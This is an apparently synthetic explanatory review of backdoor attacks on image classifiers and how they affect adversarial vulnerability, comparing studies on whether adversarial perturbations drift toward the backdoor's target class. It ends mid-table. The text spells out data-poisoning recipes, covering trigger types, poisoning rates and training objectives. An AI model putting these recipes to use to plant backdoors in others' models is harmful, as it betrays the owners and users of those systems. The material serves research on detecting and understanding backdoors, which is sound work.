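# How backdoors change a model's adversarial vulnerability and its robustness to distribution shift

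## Backdoors, adversarial examples and natural corruptions

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker implants in such a model and that appears only when the picture contains a trigger, such as a small sticker. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, usually by optimisation against a finished model, to make that model err. The attacker does not tamper with the model itself. Natural corruptions such as noise, blur, fog or compression also cause errors, but no attacker designs them to do so.

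Researchers have mostly studied backdoors and adversarial examples separately because backdoor attacks happen during training and adversarial attacks happen afterwards, as Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. But implanting a backdoor changes the model's weights, which also determine which small perturbations succeed, which wrong answers they produce, and how well the model handles blurred photographs. A backdoor could therefore change much more than the attacker intended. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from classifiers small enough to train many times.

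### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with a scenario in which a customer pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer chooses the architecture and accepts the trained weights if the network scores well on held-out pictures. Because the architecture is fixed, a dishonest trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and must find weights that both classify ordinary pictures correctly and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training data. One of their street-sign classifiers labeled stop signs bearing a special sticker as speed-limit signs, and such backdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%.

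A small case shows the recipe. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten equal classes numbered 0 to 9; class 0 is "airplane". The attacker picks 2,500 images at random (5%), stamps a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels into one corner of each, and changes all 2,500 labels to "airplane". The victim then trains as usual, which means adjusting the weights θ to make this sum small:

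Σ L(θ, x, y) over the 47,500 untouched images + Σ L(θ, x̂, 0) over the 2,500 patched ones

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the given label, and x̂ is a patched image. If a patched image of a frog is labelled "airplane", only the patch predicts that label. Gradient descent responds most to the images that the model still gets wrong, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) note in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, so the patched images strongly affect training until the model relies on the patch. Unpatched frogs keep their correct label, and the model still recognises them. Class 0 is now the target class, the output that the attacker wants for triggered inputs.

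This version, with one target class for every input, is an "all-to-one" backdoor. In the "all-to-all" version, the trigger makes the model assign each input to the class after its true one. The published attacks that Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) survey in *SoK* poison from 0.5% to 50% of the training set. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports an attack that needed a far smaller share. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with only around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of about 600,000, and the attacker didn't know the victim's model or see its data.

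### The triggers that recur

The BadNets trigger is the patch just described, a fixed pattern that overwrites the same few pixels in every image. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture p (a cartoon or random noise) into the whole image x, giving αp + (1 − α)x. The attacker can keep the mixing ratio α low in the training data to escape notice, then raise it when using the backdoor.

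*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes SIG, an attack that adds a faint ripple of brightness to training images. In an image m columns wide, the change at column j is Δ sin(2πjf/m), where Δ sets the strength and f the number of waves. The attacker adds the ripple only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. This makes the poison hard to spot, but the model has little reason to learn the trigger because it can classify the images by their ordinary features. When Turner and colleagues restricted the ordinary patch to target-class images, only one class passed 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. In the digit experiments of Barni and colleagues, which used a brightness ramp instead of the ripple, success fell quickly once fewer than 20% of the target-class images carried the signal.

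In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) trigger the backdoor by bending each image along one fixed, smooth warping field, without adding a pattern to it. The warp is too slight for most people to notice. Under ordinary poisoning, the networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore gave 10% of training images the true warp and the target label, and another 20% a randomly altered warp and the *correct* label. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and 99.55% of warped images as the target class.

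The same two researchers had earlier built a backdoor with no fixed pattern. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a second network generates a separate trigger for each image, and training penalises triggers that also work on other images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored classifier had 94.65% accuracy on clean images, and the attack succeeded 99.32% of the time. When an image carried a trigger generated for a different image, the classifier still labelled it correctly 88.16% of the time.

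*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test suite of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classifies BadNets, Blend and SIG as attacks that need only poisoned data, and WaNet and Input-Aware as attacks that need control of training. BadNets and Input-Aware triggers are local, while the other three cover the whole image, so a side effect seen with a corner patch may not appear with a warp.

### Adversarial examples

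An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss on the correct class y as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε at 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Some papers limit the overall Euclidean length of δ instead, and write ℓ2 for it. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong class t, so it makes the loss on t small:

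minimise L(θ, x + δ, t), subject to the same limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to solve either problem. For the untargeted one, each step computes

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every value by a small step η in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which clips any change larger than ε from the original back to ε. It repeats this tens of times. The targeted version replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

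To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is not proof, and an adversarial example may still exist when PGD fails to find one. If an attack has many almost equally good endpoints, a backdoor could change which wrong class the attack reaches without changing how often it succeeds, so studies of backdoors need to measure the two separately.

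PGD computes a new δ for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation is one δ that causes errors on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations from 10,000 training images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they added the smallest change that pushed that image over a class boundary, then shrank the total back within the limit. Pixel values reached about 250, and the perturbation could change each by at most 10. One such perturbation changed the predicted class on 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network.

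An adversarial patch also works on most images, but it changes only the pixels it covers, by any amount. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a patch to maximise the average log-probability of a chosen class over random images, positions, sizes and rotations. When they placed a printed patch on a table beside a banana, the network's prediction changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

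A toaster patch is used much like a BadNets trigger, but it doesn't require a backdoored model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, consider ordinary pixel-pattern backdoors the weaker attack because the attacker must change the model as well as the input, while a universal perturbation or a patch works on an unmodified model. However, a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely, whereas the design of an effective patch depends on the finished model. Gu and colleagues called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models"; on a rival view, they exploit features that the model correctly learned from its data.

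### Natural corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test of robustness to natural corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression) to the ImageNet test images at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. The benchmark measures average performance under changes chosen without regard to the model, while an adversarial attack measures worst-case performance under changes tailored to it, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

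Software produces all of these corruptions, so "natural" here means only that nobody designed them to fool the model. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, use the word only for shifts that arise in the real world, and they warn that good scores on synthetic corruptions do not always mean robustness to those shifts. They sorted 40 synthetic corruptions into six families and scored 21 models on each corruption. Scores on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same family and 0.10 if they were in different families. A backdoored model that does badly under blur may therefore perform normally under colour changes, and a single average over all corruptions can hide this difference.

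| | Who creates it | When | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger | An attacker, who chooses it freely in most attacks | Before or during training; added to inputs later | Training data or training process, then usually the input |
| Adversarial example | An attacker, by optimisation | After training, anew for each input | The model's gradients, its answers to queries, or a similar model; the input |
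| Universal perturbation or adversarial patch | An attacker, by optimisation | After training, once for all inputs | The model or a similar one, and sample images; then the input |
| Natural corruption | Nobody in particular: weather, camera, compression | When someone takes, stores or sends the image | None |

### Measurements and their controls

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. ASR excludes images from the target class because classifying a triggered airplane as "airplane" is not evidence that the trigger worked. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class, so the ASR in the worked case uses the 9,000 images outside the target class.

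Robust accuracy is accuracy on images that an attacker has perturbed within a stated limit, ε. It is hard to interpret without knowing ε and the strength of the attack. Ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models fall close to zero under PGD at ε = 8/255, so a result at that limit can't show whether one model fails at a much smaller ε than another. The target-class share is the share of untargeted adversarial examples that the model assigns to the backdoor's target class. Researchers usually report accuracy under corruption as an average over corruption types and severities, or as the drop from clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues add that these drops can be compared only between models with similar clean accuracy.

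Researchers can't tell from any of these numbers alone what a backdoor did. They need to compare the backdoored model with a clean twin, a model with the same architecture and training recipe but no poisoned data. For example, a clean model that is right on 94% of images and spreads its errors evenly will still label about 0.7% of non-airplanes "airplane", which counts toward the attack success rate (ASR). A large trigger that hides the object may raise ASR further without any backdoor. Chen and colleagues also tested a *wrong* trigger, which should leave the backdoor inactive.

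The target-class share should also be compared with chance. An untargeted attack on a CIFAR-10 image can end in any of nine wrong classes, so if all were equally likely, 1 in 9 errors (11%) would land in the target class. With a hundred classes, it would be 1 in 99 (about 1%). These figures exclude images from the target class, because errors on those images cannot land in it. Mu and colleagues report shares above 40% in backdoored CIFAR-10 models and a roughly even spread across classes in clean ones.

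The spread may be uneven even without a backdoor, though. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations drove most images towards a few "dominant labels" in an ordinary, unpoisoned GoogLeNet. If an attacker picks such a label as the target, its share will be far above chance even if the backdoor has no effect. Only a comparison with the twin's share for the *same* class can reveal this.

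Even comparison with a good twin does not rule out every explanation other than the backdoor. In the worked case, 250 of the poisoned images were aeroplanes already, so relabelling moves 2,250 images into class 0 ("airplane"), leaving it with 7,250 training labels and each of the other classes with 4,750. This imbalance alone might make a model lean towards "airplane" under attack, and ruling that out would require a second control with the same relabelling but no patch. In WaNet, a fifth of the training images carry random warps with correct labels. This is a form of data augmentation, which can make a model more robust whether or not it has a backdoor, so a fair twin would train on those warped images too.

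Two clean models that start from different random weights will not score exactly the same on any of these measures, so comparing one backdoored model with one clean counterpart cannot separate a small effect of the backdoor from chance variation between training runs. Abad and colleagues trained every configuration five times, for a total of 11,120 backdoored models and 60 clean ones.

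## Whether adversarial perturbations lead to the backdoor's target class

Untargeted attacks on Mu and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 models led to the target class far more often than to other classes, but later results conflict with this. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found no such bias, and the target class was among the least common wrong answers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found a strong bias towards the target class for some triggers and none for others.

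### The preference in convolutional networks

Mu and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 10% of the training images with the WaNet warp, making each of the ten classes the target in turn. They then ran an untargeted attack and checked how the networks classified 10,000 adversarial examples. Whichever class was the target, more than 40% of the examples were assigned to it, while a clean model's wrong answers were spread almost evenly across the classes.

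Rotating the target separates the backdoor's effect from any general tendency of CIFAR-10 networks to call perturbed images, say, "airplane", since that tendency would appear whichever class the attacker had picked. When over 40% of the examples go to the target, the other eight wrong classes share less than 60%, or under 7.5% each on average. A class was therefore a much more common wrong answer when it was the target than when it was not.

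The same thing happened with all-to-all backdoors, where adversarial examples made from one class tended to be classified as the next class. This is also evidence against class imbalance as the cause, because all-to-all poisoning removes about as many images from each class as it adds.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, extended this work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They report that adversarial examples also tended to be classified as the target class in models with BadNets, Blend, SIG and WaNet triggers, and on two further datasets, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and a set of ten ImageNet classes. The tendency appeared both when the limit was on the largest pixel change and when it was on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. It also appeared with both PGD and the C&W attack (named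 after Carlini and Wagner), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD uses whatever change the limit allows. On a CIFAR-10 model with a Blend backdoor, robust accuracy was 0.24%, so the attack succeeded on almost every image, not just on a small, unusually fragile subset.

The 40% figure is hard to compare with later ones because Mu and colleagues set the size and other settings of the adversarial attack separately for each type of backdoor. This gives the experimenter some freedom to find the settings that show the pattern most clearly.

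### Features of adversarial and triggered images

An adversarial example can be classified as the target class without using the backdoor. To check whether the examples did use it, both teams compared the features that the network computes just before its final layer. Mu and colleagues altered the same photograph in three ways, by adding the trigger, perturbing it to fool the backdoored model, and perturbing it to fool a clean model. They then measured how far the features of each adversarial example were from those of the triggered image. The backdoored model's example was closer than the clean model's, with the largest relative difference for WaNet (15.85 against 48.13) and the smallest for Input-Aware (28.66 against 40.42). SIG and Blend fell in between.

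Niu and colleagues instead measured the distance from the backdoored model's adversarial example to the triggered image and to the clean model's adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the triggered image was two to three times closer than the clean model's adversarial example for all five triggers. On GTSRB, it was about 1.4 times closer for BadNets and Input-Aware and five times closer for Blend.

Both teams suggest that the adversarial attack activates "backdoor neurons", the units that the trigger activates. This is reasonable, but these distances are weak evidence for it. A triggered image and an adversarial example that landed in the target class have the same predicted label, so their last features before the decision must be similar enough to produce that label. Even without a backdoor, an adversarial "airplane" would probably sit near other images that the model classifies as airplanes.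 In both papers' two-dimensional plots, the adversarial examples lie close to the triggered images, but also close to ordinary pictures of the target class. A better test would look at earlier layers, before the prediction is determined, as Karayalçin and colleagues later did.

### What a linear model predicts

Mu and colleagues also offer a theorem, which Niu and colleagues repeat, for the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier gives class j the score ⟨wⱼ, x⟩, the weighted sum of the pixel values with weights wⱼ, and picks the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images and labels them as the target class. If r is the adversarial perturbation and r⊥ its component along P, then with K classes

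|r⊥| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)A / √( (√2 − 1)²A² + (A + B)² )

where A = ℓ|P|² and B = √2·K / (exp(τ) + K).

The margin τ is the smallest amount by which the correct class's score exceeds any other class's on the clean training images. The theorem assumes that this margin is positive, so the model classifies all of those images correctly. The other conditions, given in the supplement to *Progressive Backdoor Erasing* (Mu, 2023), are that the margin is at least a fixed multiple of ℓ|P|² and that the perturbation is small compared with the margin. Niu and colleagues add that the training images occupy only part of the space of possible images, which leaves directions that a trigger can use and clean images do not.

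With ten classes, a margin of 5 and A = 1, exp(5) is about 148.4, so B = 14.14 / 158.4 ≈ 0.089. The numerator is 0.414 and the denominator is √(0.172 + 1.187) ≈ 1.165, which gives a bound of about 0.355. The perturbation's component along the trigger must therefore be at least 35.5% of its length. This is about twenty times the typical component for a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, which is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018.

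Raising the margin or the amount of poison doesn't take the bound much further. As B becomes negligible compared with A, the right-hand side approaches 0.414 / √1.172 ≈ 0.383, which is the sine of 22.5°. A perturbation that just meets this bound would still point 67.5° away from the trigger, and only 15% of its squared length would lie along it. Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. It may be, since the theorem sets only a minimum, but the theorem does not show it. (The supplement prints 2K where the main papers have √2·K. This lowers the worked value to 0.345 and leaves the ceiling where it is.)

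The larger gap is that the theorem and the experiment involve different kinds of attack. In the supplement's proof, r is a single perturbation for all images outside the target class, and it maximises the target class's lead over the next-highest class. This attack is universal and *targeted*, so the theorem describes the direction of a perturbation that already aims at the target class. It doesn't explain why an untargeted attack, with a new perturbation for every image, would lead to that class.

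Linear models do suggest a reason, although it goes beyond what the theorem proves. Suppose that the trigger is perpendicular to every clean image. Clean images then place no demands on the weights along P, and only the poisoned images shape them: training raises the target's weights in that direction and lowers the others'. For a clean image x of class y, write gⱼ for the lead of the correct class over class j. The shortest perturbation that removes this lead has length

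gⱼ / |w_y − wⱼ|

The backdoor doesn't change the lead over the target class, because x has no component along P. But it lengthens the difference between the two weight vectors, so the boundary with the target class moves closer to x. If the new component is as long as the old difference, the distance falls by a factor of √2, or about 29%. The boundaries with the other classes stay roughly where they were.

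If all the weight differences had the same length before the poisoning, the target would now be the nearest wrong class for any image where the correct class's lead over the target was less than 1.41 times its smallest lead over any other class. In this picture, the preference for the target depends on how strongly the model responds to the trigger and on how close the other classes already are, and two backdoored models could differ in both. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a guide to what to look for.

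### A ResNet-18 without the preference

Abad and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ResNet-18. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network for up to 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 5% or 10% of the images poisoned and class 0 as the target. The attack was untargeted PGD with ε = 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. The models misclassified most of the attacked images, but the wrong answers did not favour class 0 for BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Input-Aware. In the WaNet model, 1.03% of the examples were classified as class 0, about a tenth of what an even split across the classes would give. Mu and colleagues, who had also tested WaNet on CIFAR-10 with class 0 as one of their targets, found more than 40%.

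When Abad and colleagues aimed PGD at the backdoor's target class, class 0, with the same limit, the attack succeeded on 98.18% of images for BadNets, 96.99% for Blend and 99.07% for WaNet, but on only 22.34% for Input-Aware. So for the first three backdoors, nearly every image had an adversarial example in class 0 within the limit, even though the untargeted attack ended in a different class.

Their explanation is that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, and that the region of feature space the backdoor uses isn't near for most inputs. This can only be part of the answer, because PGD keeps raising the loss for all 20 steps, even after crossing a boundary, and those steps add up to five times the permitted change. Where it ends depends on where the correct class becomes least likely within the limit, as well as on which boundary it meets first. The explanation would fit C&W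 better, since that attack looks for the smallest change, but Niu and colleagues report the preference for the target class under C&W too.

Abad and colleagues trained clean models and checked that the triggers had no effect on them, but they do not report which classes those models predict after untargeted attacks. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the backdoor steered PGD away from class 0 (airplane) or whether these networks rarely misclassify images as airplanes anyway. The targeted results have the same limitation, because targeted attacks with perturbations of this size usually succeed on ordinary networks for any chosen class.

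If a backdoored model can produce hardly any adversarial examples in its target class, an inspector can't conclude that a model is clean just because its adversarial examples are spread evenly across classes. This conclusion doesn't require comparing the backdoored model with a clean twin. To find the backdoor in such models, Abad and colleagues added the trigger's direction in feature space to the attack's objective, a method described in a later section.

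### Target-class shares in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues tested a different architecture, the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole picture, and the final layer uses it to predict the class. The researchers took backdoored ViT-B/16 models, which have 12 blocks of layers, from the public BackdoorBench collection. The models covered three datasets and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the target was always class 0. Like Abad and colleagues, the researchers used untargeted PGD with ε = 8/255, but they ran it for five steps.

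Besides the triggers already described, the collection includes TrojanNN, which stamps a fixed pattern on one part of the image; SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image; and BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels. The table gives the target-class share, calculated from the paper's counts for 3,200 perturbed images per model. Each cell lists the results for 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning, and a dash means the researchers had no such model.

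| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (even share 11%) | CIFAR-100 (even share 1%) | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes (even share 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14%, 15%, 20% | 0.6%, 5.5%, 7.6% | – |
| Blend | 21%, 18%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2% | – |
| TrojanNN | 18%, 20%, 18% | 0.6%, 0.8%, 0.7% | 4.2%, 2.9%, 3.1% |
| Input-Aware | – | 0.5%, 0.3%, 0% | – |
| SSBA | 17%, 17%, 16% | 0.2%, 0.03%, 0.06% | 3.9%, 3.8%, 69.5% |
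| WaNet | 11%, 35%, 38% | 1.9%, 1.9%, 4.0% | 4.7%, 8.0%, 4.6% |
| BPP | 32%, 59%, 21% | 29%, 31%, 41% | – |

On CIFAR-100, the share of images that PGD sends to the target class is about 30 to 40 times an even share for BPP, but below an even share for Blend, SSBA, Input-Aware and TrojanNN. BadNets and WaNet reach around 5% at the higher poisoning rates, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that PGD sends similar percentages of images to some other classes in these models. Such shares could therefore occur without a backdoor if a few classes receive many of the misclassified images.

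These results also lack a matching clean model for comparison, but the rows of the table can partly serve as one, since all the models have the same architecture and target class. On CIFAR-10, the shares for BadNets, Blend, TrojanNN and SSBA lie between 14% and 21% regardless of trigger or poisoning rate. The simplest reading is that airplane is a fairly common wrong answer in these transformers and that these four backdoors changed little. The shares are clearly higher for WaNet at the two higher poisoning rates and BPP at the two lower ones. The researchers describe their CIFAR-10 results as closer to those of Niu and colleagues, which is true of these four WaNet and BPP models but much less so of the others.

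### Following the backdoor inside the transformer

The target-class share records only where an attack ends. Karayalçin and colleagues also asked which route it takes through the network. Because they knew the triggers, they could pass each image through the model with and without its trigger and subtract one set of internal activations from the other. The average of these differences at layer l is the backdoor direction:

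rₗ = average of (activation of triggered image − activation of the same image without the trigger)

They first checked that this direction controls the backdoor rather than merely accompanying it. Across 33 models whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time, adding the direction to every token of clean images at one layer made the models classify 93.7% of them as the target class. They then removed the direction from the weights that write into the tokens. The attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7% on average, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the Blend attack on CIFAR-100 largely survived.

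For each adversarial example, they then computed the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the change that the perturbation caused in the CLS token. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposed. The useful comparison is between examples that the model assigned to the target class and those it assigned to other classes, because the values mean little on their own. In the first layers of the CIFAR-100 SSBA models, for instance, the cosine is around −0.6 for nearly all adversarial examples, whichever class they are assigned to.

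On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, the triggers differed sharply on this comparison. At layer 6, the average cosine for BPP was 0.77 for examples that reached the target class and 0.32 for the rest. For WaNet, the figures were 0.68 and −0.12. For BadNets, they were 0.03 and 0.04, and a difference appeared only near the output, with 0.27 and 0.02 at layer 11. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute that late difference mostly to the prediction itself, since any image the model is about to classify as class 0 will look somewhat like other images with that prediction. Adversarial examples on the BadNets model did sometimes reach the target class, but they seem to have done so as they might have in a clean model.

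This is better evidence than the distances between final features. It also shows that the share of examples reaching the target class, whether large or small, does not establish whether perturbations used the backdoor. Only 60 of the 3,200 examples reached the target class in that WaNet model, yet most of them moved along the backdoor direction. In the CIFAR-10 WaNet model with 10% poisoning, 1,203 examples did, but their average cosine in the middle layers was only about 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Some of those examples probably used the backdoor, while others reached class 0 in another way.

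### Attacks that start from triggered images

Karayalçin and colleagues also ran the attack in the opposite direction. They started with images that carried the trigger, which the model assigned to class 0, and used 15 PGD steps to push them out of that class. On CIFAR-100, the model then assigned roughly 18% to 33% of these images to their original class for every trigger except TrojanNN, even though they could have ended up in any of 99 classes. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the range was 46% to 71%, again excluding TrojanNN. This makes sense if the perturbation cancels the trigger, since the image still shows the original object.

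The activations support that interpretation. In the later layers, the change in the CLS token pointed strongly against the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, the average cosine at layer 9 was about −0.9 for SSBA and Blend, −0.7 for WaNet and −0.8 for BPP. For Input-Aware, it was near zero at layer 9 and reached −0.78 only at layer 11. Except with TrojanNN, the values were nearly the same for images that returned to their original class and images that moved to some other class. PGD apparently had to undo the trigger to move an image out of the target class, whichever class it moved to.

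Triggered images can be hard to return to their original class under TrojanNN. For the CIFAR-100 model with 10% poisoning, the paper reports a return rate of 47.6%, but by its counts only 156 of 3,200 images returned. The two figures agree if the percentage covers only the roughly 330 images that left the target class. In that case, nine out of ten triggered images kept the attacker's label through all 15 steps.

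An attack that starts from a clean image can reach a wrong class in many ways, including through the backdoor. But an attack that starts from a triggered image can't easily avoid the backdoor, because the backdoor is the reason for the image's current label.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The experiments on CIFAR-10 differ in many respects at once:

| | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues |
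|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights | ViT-B/16 |
| Clean accuracy | 94–95% | 79% | About 95% |
| Target class | Each of the ten in turn | Class 0 | Class 0 |
| Poisoned images | 10% | 5% or 10% | 1%, 5% or 10% |
| Untargeted attack | Settings adapted to each backdoor | PGD, ε = 8/255, 20 steps | PGD, ε = 8/255, 5 steps |
| Wrong answers on a clean model | Nearly even | Not reported | Not reported |
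| Target-class share | Over 40% | 1.03% for WaNet; no preference for the others | 11–59% |

**Number of classes.** Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the preference is largely confined to datasets with few classes, but their results are mixed. With the architecture and attack held fixed, the Blend share falls from 19% on CIFAR-10 to 0.2% on CIFAR-100. An even share also falls, from 11% to 1%, but the BadNets share with 10% poisoning rises from 1.8 times an even share to 7.5 times. The SSBA model with a share of 69.5% has 200 classes. The number of classes also cannot explain why Abad and colleagues saw no preference on CIFAR-10, which has only ten.

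**Visible and subtle triggers.** An adversarial attack with a small limit ε can't draw a bright patch. In the BadNets attack that Abad and colleagues used, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels covers 27 of an image's 3,072 colour values. Turning a black pixel white raises each of its colour values by 255 steps, and ε allows eight, about 3% of the change. Their Blend trigger moves each value by at most 51 steps, so the perturbation could reproduce that pattern at roughly a sixth of its strength. Wei points out in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that if a trigger changes every pixel by no more than ε, the triggered image is an adversarial example. An attack that maximises the loss could then happen to activate the backdoor, but it won't necessarily do so.

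The cosine results fit this account well, as Karayalçin and colleagues also conclude. Perturbations followed the backdoor direction for BPP and WaNet, and for SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, all of which have faint triggers, but not for the BadNets patch. The account explains the target-class share less well. SSBA is just as faint on CIFAR-100, where almost no adversarial examples reached the target class. WaNet has one of the subtlest triggers, yet it produced the 1.03% that Abad and colleagues report. Niu and colleagues report the preference for the target class even for BadNets.

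A larger ε might make untargeted attacks lead to the target class more often. Poisoned training teaches the model to predict the target class confidently when the trigger is present, whatever else the picture shows, so the loss on the correct class should be very high for such inputs. PGD increases the loss, but it might reach only ordinary neighbouring classes unless ε is large enough to reach the region that the backdoor uses. Mu and colleagues adapted their attack settings to each backdoor, which leaves room for such an effect. But this is a guess, because none of these studies held a model fixed and reported how often untargeted attacks led to the target class as ε or the number of steps changed.

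**Pretraining.** Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network may add the backdoor to its existing features, which would change its class boundaries less than training from scratch. But Mu and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights for their Tiny-ImageNet models, and they still report that adversarial perturbations tend to lead to the target class. Pretraining alone is therefore unlikely to remove this tendency, though none of these studies trained the same network both with and without pretraining.

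**Clean accuracy.** A model that misclassifies a fifth of ordinary test images probably has many others close to a boundary with a similar class. For those images, the nearest wrong answer may be "cat" or "truck" regardless of the backdoor, as in the linear picture above. This could explain the result in Abad and colleagues, where accuracy was 79%. Their VGG-19 models reached 88% on CIFAR-10 and would be a useful check, but the paper shows the distribution of wrong answers only for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the BPP transformer with 5% poisoning had an accuracy of 72% and a target-class share of 31%. Low accuracy therefore does not rule out a preference for the target class, although the comparison is imperfect because CIFAR-100 is harder and has more classes.

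**Amount of poison and strength of the backdoor.** Mu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images, as did Abad and colleagues in half of their models, so the poisoning rate can't explain why their results conflict. Within the transformers, the rate has an irregular effect. As it increases, the WaNet share on CIFAR-10 rises from 11% to 38%, the Blend share hardly changes, and the BPP share rises from 32% to 59%, then falls to 21%. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, since there is only one model per setting.

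The convolutional models do differ in how well the trigger works. WaNet succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images in Mu and colleagues but on only 60.29% in Abad and colleagues. A partly learned backdoor might well attract fewer adversarial examples, but adversarial examples for the BadNets model in Abad and colleagues did not favor the target class, even though the backdoor's success rate was 97.3%. Backdoors with similar success rates can also affect untargeted attacks very differently. On Tiny-ImageNet, the SSBA backdoor worked on 98.9% of triggered images with 5% poisoning and on 99.3% with 10%, while the target-class share rose from 3.8% to 69.5%.

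The transformer results allow direct comparisons for only three of these explanations, the trigger, the dataset and the poisoning rate, and each seems to matter in some cases but not in others. The studies by Mu and colleagues and by Abad and colleagues differ in ε, pretraining and accuracy all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. The way the attacker implants the backdoor may also matter. When the attacker writes it directly into the weights, without poisoned data, the model can lack a preference for the target class altogether, as the next section describes.

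## Whether a backdoor makes a model easier to attack overall

A backdoor can change which wrong answers a model gives without making wrong answers easier to cause. Suppose an attacker must change a picture of a frog by 2 steps out of 255 before a clean model labels it "cat". If the model's backdoored counterpart labels the frog "airplane" after a change of 2 steps, the backdoor has redirected the error, but the model is no weaker. If 1 step is enough to cause an error, the model is weaker, whichever wrong label it gives. Researchers can measure this weakness with robust accuracy or the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but not with the target-class share.

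### Why the standard test can miss a difference

Ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models have almost no accuracy left at the usual limit of ε = 8/255, so a clean twin of Niu and colleagues' Blend model would probably score about as low as the backdoored one. Because of this floor effect, two models can both score zero even if they differ greatly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model ordinarily trained on data with 5% poison misclassified only 1% of its training images normally but all of them under attack.

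As an invented example of what the floor hides, suppose the smallest successful perturbations for ten images are 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.9 steps on a clean twin, and each is half as large on the backdoored model.

| Limit ε (invented data) | Robust accuracy, clean twin | Robust accuracy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
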